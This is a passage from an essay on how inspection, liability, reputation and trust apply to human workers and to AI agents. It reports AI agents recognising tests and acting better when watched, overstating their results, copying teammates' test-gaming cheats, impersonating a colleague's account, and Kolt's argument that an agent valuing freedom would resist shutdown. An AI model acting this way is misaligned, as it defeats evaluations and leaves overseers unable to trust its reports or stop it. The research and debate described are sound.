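Almost a fifth of the money was missing even in villages that knew the auditors were coming, partly because an audit may not prove theft. A missing receipt looks suspicious, but it doesn't show that anyone stole money. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. For example, half the villages hadn't kept the daily spending ledger properly, and 38% hadn't followed the purchasing rules.

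The auditors don't seem to have been completely corrupt, because the villages they gave better administrative scores also had less money missing according to the engineers. The auditors could apparently recognize badly run projects but couldn't show that anyone had stolen from them.

The penalties were also weak. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and officials who had stolen money more often had to return it publicly. Repayment alone can't deter a thief unless detection is certain. An official who steals $1,000 and has a 30% chance of having to give it back keeps $700 on average, so any deterrence has to come from embarrassment or some other loss.

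Losing an election could be that loss. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. The working paper version, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2005), reports that audits were particularly effective when the head was up for re-election and earlier results suggested a close race. The deterrence condition predicts this, since a higher chance of detection matters more to officials who have more to lose.

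Some of the missing 19.2% may not have been stolen, because the figure depends on an estimate of how much material builders normally lose. If losses on the test roads were smaller than normal, the engineers would have overestimated theft in both groups. The difference between the groups is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

### Workers who cannot pay

An official who loses an election has at least lost something. A penalty in money has no effect beyond what the worker owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. This person will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because the most anyone can collect is $30,000. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the damages they owe judgment-proof. If *A* is what the worker owns, the deterrence condition becomes

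*d* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*) > *g*.

If the builder who could save $30,000 by taking a shortcut owns only $80,000, a $150,000 penalty deters the builder no more than an $80,000 one. To deter the shortcut, the client would need a 37.5% chance of detecting it instead of 20%.

Judgment-proof workers, who can't pay for all the harm they might cause, have too little reason to be careful. They also take on dangerous jobs that they would refuse if they had to pay in full. They have little reason to buy insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. In Shavell's example, that share is seven tenths of the premium for full coverage.

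For people with few assets, a negligence rule, which makes them pay only if they were careless, works better than a rule that makes them pay for any accident, provided a court can tell whether they were careful. Suppose a $1,500 precaution reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 6%. The precaution is worth taking, because it saves $4,000 of expected harm. But if the worker has only $30,000 and must pay for any accident, it saves the worker just $1,200, which is less than it costs. If the worker has to pay only after failing to take the precaution, taking it removes the whole expected liability of $3,000, so the worker will take it.

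A government could require workers to own a minimum amount of assets before taking on risky work. This would exclude people with too little to lose, but also careful people who are poor. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) concludes that the best requirement is lower than the full harm the work could cause, because a higher one would exclude too many people whose work is worth the risk.

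The other common requirement is insurance. Shavell considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected loss is $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. A policy that covers $500,000 would cost $5,000. That is half of the expected harm, but it might deter the person from taking the job unless it is worthwhile.

Insurance makes the person more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are. The person then saves $500 in premiums by lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, compared with only $100 without insurance. Otherwise the premium is the same however careful they are, so they have less reason to be careful, and compulsory insurance can be worse than a minimum-asset rule. Insurance still requires checking, because someone has to find out whether the builder installed the waterproofing before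 the insurer can reward it.

The law also often makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work. An employee who earns $60,000 a year could not pay for a $2 million mistake, but the employer might be able to. The employer can also train the employee, supervise the work and refuse jobs that are too risky. Shavell points out that governments can extend liability in the same way from a small company to the general contractor on a project. As with insurance, extending liability improves care most directly when the party that pays can see how the work is done. A general contractor that never visits the site may have to pay for a subcontractor's shortcut without being able to prevent it.

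Some owners avoid paying by keeping their assets elsewhere, for example by setting up a separate company for each project. Courts sometimes make the owners pay anyway. The state can also enforce safety rules directly or threaten people with prison, which can deter even someone with no money. Prison is expensive for society, though, and prosecutors have to prove the crime.

### Foresight and timing

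A penalty changes how people work only if they have something to lose and can foresee the loss while they can still avoid it. The Indonesian teams learned about the audits before they bought any materials. A surprise audit of a finished road might have recovered some money, but it would have come too late to affect how much gravel went into that road. Workers don't need to know the exact odds, but they need some idea of what will happen if someone finds the fault. A penalty can't directly prevent an honest mistake, although it may persuade the worker to check the work again.

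The worker must also still be reachable when the fault appears. Builders usually are, at least for a while, and many also care about future business, but it is much less clear that an AI agent meets any of these requirements. Even with a builder, a fault can appear too late. If the wall without waterproofing starts to leak in the third year, the client will already have paid out the retained $50,000, and a two-year warranty will have expired. The client can still sue, but the company that built the wall may no longer exist.

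## Reputation, selection and colleagues who report

A builder who plans to stay in business has a reason to waterproof a wall even if leaks wouldn't appear until after the warranty expires, because a client with a damp wall will hire someone else next time. A client who knows this can inspect less. Trust here means accepting work with less checking because of what the client knows about the worker.

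The client may know that the worker has future business to lose, that the worker has a good record, or that people nearby would notice bad work and speak up. These fail under different conditions, so it helps to know which one the client is relying on.

### Future business

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, 1981) explains how repeat business keeps sellers honest. A contractor who cuts a corner saves money once, but if the client finds out, they lose the profit on every later job. Honest work pays if that lost profit, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is more than the saving. Only profit above what the contractor could earn elsewhere counts, because losing a client doesn't hurt someone who can replace the income the next day. Clients therefore have to pay somewhat more than the lowest price at which an honest contractor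 could do the job.

Suppose the refund contractor earns $1,500 more on each job for the wholesaler than on other work, and expects eight more jobs. Guessing at the hardest invoices would save the contractor $4,000, but there is a 50% chance that the wholesaler would find out and end the relationship. The expected loss is 50% × 8 × $1,500, or $6,000, which is more than guessing would save. If only five jobs were left, the expected loss would be $3,750, and the contractor would come out $250 ahead on average by guessing.

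On the last job, the contractor has no future work to lose by guessing. If both sides know which job is the last, the problem can spread to earlier jobs. The wholesaler expects guessing on the last job and won't pay extra for it, so the contractor has less to lose by guessing on the job before, and so on. It helps if nobody knows when the relationship will end.

Reputation also does nothing about defects that the buyer never discovers. A customer whose refund is $12 too small will probably never notice, and neither will the wholesaler. If there is no chance of discovery, the prospect of future business gives the seller no reason to prevent the defect, however much business is at stake.

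A worker who can change names can escape a bad reputation and lose only the time and effort it takes to build a new one. The person or group using the name Jia Tan spent two years earning other developers' trust before planting the XZ backdoor and, as far as anyone knows, lost only that name afterward.

### Clean records

Employers often select workers by looking at their past. In ACFE's 2026 study, 64% of the victim organizations had run a background check on the perpetrator before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found no red flags. About 56% of all the perpetrators had therefore passed a check. Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026) gives this share as 88%, which is the figure for only those whose employers had checked.

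This finding doesn't show whether background checks work, because the study leaves out everyone who failed a check and didn't get the job. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 applicants would steal from it if hired, and ten of those 50 have a record of fraud. Rejecting the ten prevents a fifth of the thefts, but everyone who later steals from the company will still have passed the check.

A background check can only find what somebody recorded, though, and 88% of the perpetrators had never been charged with fraud, partly because employers often don't report it. They referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in 2008, and 72% of the referrals led to a conviction. So about 39% of the cases produced a criminal record that the next employer could find. ACFE's research director, Mason Wilder, told Security Management that not referring a case makes the fraudster "some other organization's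 problem". Of the organizations that didn't refer a case, 35% cited fear of bad publicity.

Some employers also keep people they have already caught committing fraud. Employers had previously punished or fired 14% of the perpetrators for fraud, and in about two thirds of those cases the employer was the organization they later defrauded.

A licence lets a client rely on the licensing body's selection and gives the holder something to lose. But it only shows that the holder met the standard when that body last checked. Testwell, for example, had a licence while it was faking concrete tests.

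### Long service and larger thefts

ACFE found that fraudsters who had been with the organization longer took more, so an employee of ten years is not necessarily a safer choice than a newcomer.

| Time with the organization | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |

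One explanation is that colleagues stop checking someone they have known for years, and that person learns which checks nobody carries out. The other is that people who stay tend to get promoted, and the median loss rose with seniority, from $50,000 for ordinary employees to $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives.

Rank alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose ordinary employees take $50,000 on average and executives take $475,000, however long they have worked at the organization. If executives make up 5% of the fraudsters in their first year and 35% of those with more than ten years, the average loss is about $71,000 in the first group and $199,000 in the second, even though length of service has no effect of its own. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people of the same rank, such as new managers and managers who have ten years of service.

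There is some evidence for the opportunity explanation. The median loss was $65,000 at organizations that rotated jobs or required vacations, and $128,000 at the others. Both practices put somebody else in charge of the work for a while, so they should help if the problem is that nobody else looks at it. But organizations that require vacations probably have other good controls too.

The table suggests that the loss is larger when trust in a long-serving employee turns out to be misplaced, so a client shouldn't stop checking altogether just because checks haven't found anything for years. The table doesn't show that long-serving employees are more likely to steal, because that would require knowing how many honest people had worked there equally long.

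### Colleagues who speak up

Tips expose more frauds than any other detection method. Employees provide 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. These people often notice something odd in the course of their own work, without looking for fraud, which makes them hard for a fraudster to plan around.

It is less clear how an organization can get more tips. Fraud awareness training could have only a small effect. ACFE reports that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, based on the fact that 71% of the employees who did so had received training. But 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so you would expect about 67% of the tips to come from trained employees even if training made no difference.

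Colleagues can also join in the fraud, and 49% of the cases involved two or more perpetrators. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more, probably in part because people who are supposed to check each other can agree not to.

### What an AI agent has to lose

An AI agent has no income to protect, and the copy that does the refund job usually stops running when the job ends, so it has no future jobs to lose. Giving agents a legal identity would not change this unless they also had something to lose under it.

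The company that trained the model does have future sales at stake, and it can respond by making its next model more honest. So reputation can still improve the work, but it does so during training, months before an agent decides whether to guess at an invoice. It also affects only defects that customers notice. If they notice a badly written report more easily than a wrong refund, the company has more reason to improve the reports than the refunds.

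Customers also need to know which model did the work. When Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 flagged a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, could answer it instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its index. A customer who files all of that work under "Fable 5" is mixing two models' results in one record.

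### A record shared by many copies

A model's record can cover many more jobs than a person's, because thousands of copies do similar work. If a contractor has completed 20 jobs without a serious fault, the sampling formula gives an upper limit of 14% on their fault rate, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 such jobs by copies of the same model, the limit is 0.1%. Both limits assume that clients would have noticed any serious faults and that the next job resembles the earlier ones. The copies also share weaknesses, so a single fault may affect every client at once.

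An agent's track record can become a less reliable guide when its model is updated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Its overall behavior was better than that of Mythos 5 but slightly worse than that of Opus 5, and it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. That last difference could matter a lot to the wholesaler if someone emails the agent to say that the manager has approved a refund.

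Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later. The card reports that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, and conversations about surveillance worse. At this pace, a model may be out of date before a client has given it enough work to judge it.

The wholesaler should check the new version more heavily for a while, but it should keep some of what it learned from the old one. It could start by giving the new version old jobs whose correct answers it already knows, but it should keep those answers where the agent can't find them.

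### Models that recognize tests

Much of a new model's record comes from tests, and models are getting better at recognizing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real transcript, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

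This measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted or acts on it. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it recognizes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave two versions of Fable a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

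The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it find out. But peralice noticed a related pattern in a wider set of tests. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, yet it seemed to exploit weak scoring and overstate its results about as much. It may just have learned to avoid obvious traps. At first peralice thought some of the recorded cheating was a scoring error because the model's description of its work looked honest, but that description turned out to be false.

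Anthropic looks for signs that its models recognize they are being tested, both inside the models and in what they write. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these signs were connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

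Anthropic did run such a test on an older model, Opus 4.6. When it suppressed the model's internal signs of test recognition, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model might detect misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested. If so, it would also do this in real use, and the audit would be less misleading.

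Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's statements about being tested had at most small effects on its answers, and another in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

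People also behave better when they expect an inspection, as the villagers in Olken's experiment did. It would therefore be a mistake to use the amount missing in villages that expected an audit to estimate the amount missing elsewhere. Using test results to decide how little to check a model in real use risks the same mistake.

The wholesaler can avoid some of this by building its record from real jobs and rechecking a random sample of each. It could also tell the agent, truthfully, that it will do so. If Fable 5.2 responds the same way to one line of text in ordinary work, announcing an audit might prevent some shortcuts with almost no effort. The wholesaler would still have to do the rechecks to find out whether it had.

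### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, so an agent's nearest colleagues may be other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when one agent in a team cheats, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80% of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An honest agent could submit a correct program or report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote a program that gave the wrong answer to pass the test.

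Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put Luna agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a shared file of their teammates' earlier programs. An automatic check marked each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

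The teammates account for only part of the increase from 7% to 94%. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, 44% of Luna agents cheated when the file had none, and 96% when it had one. Other OpenAI models started lower, but one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

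Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But it was the only Anthropic model tested, and Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the older Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The 94% comes from one model in one setup, so it can't be generalized to all AI agents.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file still copied the approach. This may be partly because agents can learn a working method from the file. Similarly, people can learn to write a better false expense claim by seeing a colleague's rejected one.

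The habit of cheating carried over to new work mainly within the same conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. Starting a new agent for each job might therefore prevent some of the carryover.

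Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. After the first round of exposure, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. When Vaid planted honest agents that posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated stayed at 12%.

The timing of warnings mattered. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the file had already marked the cheat as accepted. A note in the file above an honest agent's code made almost no difference. Vaid recommends that the system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

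These experiments show what a warning can do, but not how often agents would give one, because Vaid arranged the warnings. The tasks were also all programming problems with a test that no program could pass without cheating, which is an unusually strong temptation. Opus 5.5's 84 reports are better evidence that an agent will speak up, although its instructions were to report a task it couldn't complete. Vaid also describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no way to stop it.

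An employee who finds that colleagues are cheating can go to a manager or call a hotline. If an agent can only write to its teammates, its warning will go to agents that may already be copying the cheat, so a company should probably give it a way to reach a person who can stop the work.

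## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents

A company can easily give an agent a way to reach a manager. Many other safeguards are harder to copy, because they depend on something about the worker, such as a career or a good name, that nobody can simply add to a program. This leads to a pessimistic argument about giving long jobs to AI agents:

1. Inspection finds only part of what is wrong with a piece of work.
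2. Much of the reliability of human work therefore comes from incentives and trust.
3. Incentives and trust need a worker who has something to lose, keeps a lasting identity and can foresee the consequences of bad work.
4. AI agents lack these things.

If all of this is true, inspections copied from human practice will give a company less assurance when the worker is an agent.

Inspection misses a lot. The BMJ's reviewers found only 29% of the major errors in a paper. Skill also makes work reliable, so incentives and trust may not account for all the reliability that inspection leaves unexplained. A contractor who understands currency conversion will usually get it right even if nobody would ever notice a mistake. Clients can choose skilled agents as well as skilled people, so the reliability that comes from skill may carry over.

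An agent with nothing to lose could still do excellent work, but the client would have one less reason to expect it.

### Kolt's version and his warning

In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt reviews the usual ways of controlling a human agent: incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. He thinks all of them fit AI agents badly.

Incentives work on self-interest, and an AI agent doesn't care about money by default. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who cheats the shareholders lacks motivation to serve them, but an AI customer service agent that gives wrong information about an unfamiliar case lacks competence, which a bonus wouldn't fix. Lack of competence explains only some failures, though, because an agent that takes a shortcut researchers have planted in a task may be quite capable of doing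 the task properly.

Monitoring AI agents is expensive because they work fast and in large numbers. It is also odd to rely on people to supervise systems meant to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but Kolt points out that they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that their monitoring may lead people to rely on agents more.

To enforce an agreement, a client can dismiss a human agent, sue them or ruin their reputation. Switching off an AI agent may harm a business that depends on it, and fines and prison don't deter a system that doesn't value money or freedom.

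Kolt warns that trying to solve this by giving agents things to lose could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its client. If the refund agent could keep whatever computing time it saved, for example, it would have the same reason as a dishonest contractor to guess at the hardest invoices. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, which is one of the main ways people can stop it.

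### Checks that cover the whole requirement

Some checks miss almost nothing. If a formal proof shows that a program follows the written discount rules on every possible invoice, the wholesaler doesn't need to know whether its author was careful, honest or worried about getting the next job. The wholesaler doesn't need incentives or trust for that requirement, so it doesn't matter that an agent lacks them.

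But such checks usually cover only part of what the client wants. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 deliveries contain one serious fault and a human reviewer catches 40% of these, so 12 faulty deliveries get through. The client then adds tests that catch every fault of certain kinds, which account for 15 of the 20. The reviewer catches two of the remaining five, and three get through.

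That is a large improvement, and it works equally well for people and agents. But all three remaining faults are in the part that no test covers. For that part, the client still relies on an inspection that misses most faults, so the pessimistic argument applies again. A client who can extend complete tests to more of the job should therefore do so before hiring more reviewers, and then have the reviewers focus on what the tests don't cover.

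### Training instead of pay

A better objection is that agents don't need the kind of incentives humans do, because developers can shape an agent's behavior directly. A bonus gives a worker a reason to be careful, but the worker still decides whether it is worth the effort. Training changes what the model tends to do. It affects every copy of the model, and it works even if the agent owns nothing and never thinks about the future. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes training as building responses to incentives into the model.

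There is some evidence that training can make AI agents honest, at least on one task, even when they have no wages or careers at stake. In the experiments on cheating in teams of agents, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while most of the agents running on one OpenAI model copied a cheat they had seen succeed. None of these agents had a wage or career to lose, so the difference presumably came mostly from how the companies had trained them.

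But a developer can't be sure what a model has learned. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy that gets scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is fine. They also describe a version of ChatGPT that learned to please users and encouraged some of them in dangerous ideas. OpenAI released that version even though it had a lot of reputation to lose.

Training can also encourage conflicting behavior. Developers reward a model for following instructions and ethical guidelines, and separately for solving problems that a computer can check. Arbel and colleagues think the second kind of training makes models both inclined to pursue goals persistently and better at doing so. This persistence is useful when a model has to debug a program for ten hours, but it may lead the model to cheat when there is no other way to pass a test.

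The wholesaler also didn't train the agent and can't see how the developer trained it, so it can judge the agent only by its past behavior. Training can replace incentives as a reason for good work, but the client still needs evidence that the training succeeded. Much of that evidence comes from tests that models increasingly recognize as tests.

### Whether the economics applies at all

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the pessimistic argument that delegating to ever more capable AI would leave people worse off. He argues that economists have studied delegation for decades and haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models typically assume a perfectly rational agent, and the losses are still modest.

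Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs someone to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that hiring cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off, and Hanson thinks anyone who believes AI is different should have to explain why.

The weakness of this argument is that most of these models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. Suppose a model lets the refund contractor either calculate each refund or guess. The economist can then work out what bonus and penalty will make calculating worthwhile. But in a simulated company, an agent that couldn't find a colleague on the chat system renamed another account with that colleague's name. The model doesn't include that action because nobody thought of it. The losses are modest partly because the models leave out such surprises.

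Economists could add harmful actions that the principal overlooks to their models, but they would have to assume which ones, and that assumption would largely determine the size of the loss. Very few existing models have an agent more capable than the principal, and most assume that courts will enforce the contract. Small changes in a model's setup can also change the best contract completely.

Hanson could fairly answer that human clients also fail to foresee what their contractors will do, and that people mostly cope. AI agents also meet only some of the conditions he lists as making delegation harder. Delegation is harder when agents are unique, but copies of a model aren't, so competition between suppliers should limit what any of them can extract. It is also harder when agents can coordinate easily, which copies may do better than people. The economic literature therefore doesn't settle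 how large losses from AI agents will be.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) are more optimistic about applying economics to AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, they consider a supervising agent that hands parts of a job to other agents, and argue that economists' tools apply whenever those agents have private information and goals of their own.

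The main example is a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. If the miner's wage is fixed at zero, the miner doesn't work hard and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

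The bonus works because the miner wants $100. It is unclear what would replace the money for a refund agent, so the bonus is the hardest tool to carry over. Screening, or testing workers before hiring them, carries over much better because it doesn't require the worker to want anything.

### Making a person or company pay

An AI agent can't pay damages, but the company that built it or the company that uses it often can. It therefore matters less that the agent itself has nothing to lose, as long as the law holds someone else liable for its actions.

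The law on liability for AI agents is unsettled. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that liability depends partly on whether courts treat an agent as a product or as something closer to a worker. A manufacturer is generally liable for a defective product however careful it was. For a service, courts ask whether the provider took reasonable care. An employer can also be liable for hiring someone without proper checks or failing to supervise them, and Gabison and Xian apply both ideas to companies that use AI agents. If a court agreed, a wholesaler that let an untested agent issue refunds could be liable for choosing it badly.

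Europe has moved toward the product approach. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the directive covers defects that arise when a system keeps learning after release. If the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds court-ordered technical evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives developers a reason to keep good logs. But product liability mainly protects people who suffer injury or property damage, so a wholesaler that only lost money by paying the wrong refunds would probably have to rely on its contract.

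*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the lack of established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents as an open problem. Besides product liability, it mentions proposals to make companies give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense. These proposals could matter when an agent causes many small losses that no single victim would sue over.

A company might also defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that this defense should fail, because published incidents have already shown that agents exceed their instructions and do things nobody can undo. A company can be liable if it could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if it couldn't have foreseen exactly how it would happen. A developer might instead blame a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would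 allow that defense only for sophisticated tricks, since otherwise weak safeguards could help a developer escape liability.

Courts could also write some of the older safeguards into the duty of care. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes requiring developers to make an agent ask for confirmation before it makes a large payment, publishes a factual claim or does something irreversible. This requirement would be a legally enforceable hold point. A single permission when the user sets up the agent wouldn't be enough, because the agent may go on acting for months.

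### What liability leaves out

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but the company still has to find out what its agent is doing. It will probably test agents before using them and check more of their work. Liability can't make up for faults that this inspection can't find.

Employers are in a similar position with their staff, except that the staff also have something to lose. Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if the law could punish only Walmart, and not the employee, when an employee murdered people. Walmart can screen applicants and supervise employees, but it can't read their minds, whereas the employee can prevent the crime by not committing it. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents will often be in the employee's position, because an agent makes many decisions that no person reviews.

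Sometimes there may be nobody to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. *Operational Agency* (2026) raises the problem of platforms where agents deal mainly with other agents. If an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, each with a different owner, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one person's choices. Gabison and Xian point out that even within one company's team of agents, holding only the coordinating agent liable does nothing to improve the agents under it.

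These cases are far from the wholesaler's refund job, where everyone knows who is running the agent. For ordinary work, a client can keep most of the old financial safeguards by hiring a contractor who uses the agent. Suppose the agent costs $50 to run and the contractor charges $2,500 for the finished job. Nearly all of that price pays the contractor to check and guarantee the work. The wholesaler can still hold back part of the fee, demand a warranty and take its business elsewhere. If it runs the agent itself, it saves $2,450 but has to check the work and has no contractor to correct wrong refunds.

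The contractor must be able to pay damages. A one-person firm whose agents handle $100,000 in refunds a day may be no more able to pay a court judgment than the agents are.

### Giving agents an identity and assets

Some legal scholars would rather hold the agents themselves accountable. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which works out which AI systems share the same goals so that a penalty affects the system that misbehaved.

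They explain the second task with a story about identical twins. Whenever Betty does something wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, one will take the punishment while the other carries on, and only punishing both will deter them. It is hard to say which case applies to a job that involves 17 copies of one model, a few copies of another and some programs that no longer exist.

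One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI systems run. It could own property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate traceable to its human owners. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the agents in charge would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep control away from agents with other goals. A-corps that did this badly would run out of resources and disappear.

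Arbel and colleagues therefore disagree with Kolt about whether agents must have human-like self-interest before penalties can work. In their view, an agent that is trying to finish any task already has a reason to protect the resources it needs. But this holds only if the agent will need those resources later. A copy that exists only to finish the refund job loses nothing if a court empties the account a month afterwards. An agent with long-term plans could gain by spending less effort on the client's job, which is Kolt's worry. An A-corp would then face much the same temptations as a human contractor. Weeding out bad A-corps would also take time, and customers would bear many of the losses in the meantime.

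Leibo and colleagues point to older precedents for suing things. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. Under Roman law, a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave's business dealings, and this fund capped what the owner could owe. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a deposit or an insurance policy attached to each agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) similarly suggests that agents post cryptocurrency as collateral, but recommends relying on human sponsors at first.

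A deposit could deter an agent from guessing or compensate the people harmed by its guesses, and these purposes can require very different amounts. Suppose guessing at the hard invoices saves an agent $40 worth of computing, and the client would notice 20% of the time. If the agent cared about losing its deposit, $200 would be enough to deter it, because the expected loss (20% of $200) would cancel the $40 saving. But if the guesses cost customers $30,000, a $200 deposit would cover very little of their loss. A $30,000 deposit would cover all of it even if the agent didn't care about losing the money, and would give whoever put up the deposit a reason to choose a better agent.

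People have trouble escaping a bad record because they can't easily change their faces, fingerprints or relationships. But Leibo and colleagues note that an agent could clone itself and get new credentials, much as a dishonest owner closes an indebted company and reopens it under another name. They suggest registers that record which agent created which, so that penalties can also apply to an agent's copies.

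Certification is a more modest proposal. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers agents that act inside a user's account on somebody else's website. It proposes requiring the website to admit any agent that meets set standards, for example on security and record-keeping, while leaving it free to block others. The paper supports this with an economic model and simulations, but the proposal has not yet been tested in a trial. Certification does have an advantage over fines, because withdrawing a certificate stops a faulty agent even if the agent doesn't respond to penalties.

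### What agents allow that employees do not

AI agents can also be checked in ways that no employee would accept or that would cost far too much with people.

The most obvious safeguard to carry over is a complete record. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to log everything they do, and can often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. An employer has nothing like this for a human contractor, who may not remember why they chose a method three weeks ago. But Rauba and colleagues point out that much stays hidden. A supervisor doesn't see all the information the agent had when it made a decision, nobody can easily interpret the billions of numbers inside the model, and the agent's later explanation may leave out its actual reasons. Even if a log proves that the agent opened the discount rules, it can't prove that the agent took them into account.

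Rerunning an agent can help show which rules affected its work. The wholesaler can restore the agent to the moment before it calculated a refund, change one clause in the discount rules, and see whether the refund changes. If it doesn't, the agent was probably ignoring the clause. You can't do this with a person, who will remember the first attempt.

The result may vary by chance, though, so one rerun proves little. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 10% of runs, it takes 22 reruns to have a 90% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The agent must also run in a sealed copy of the company's systems, or each rerun could send a customer a real refund. And a rerun can't reproduce an email exchange if the other person has since changed their mind.

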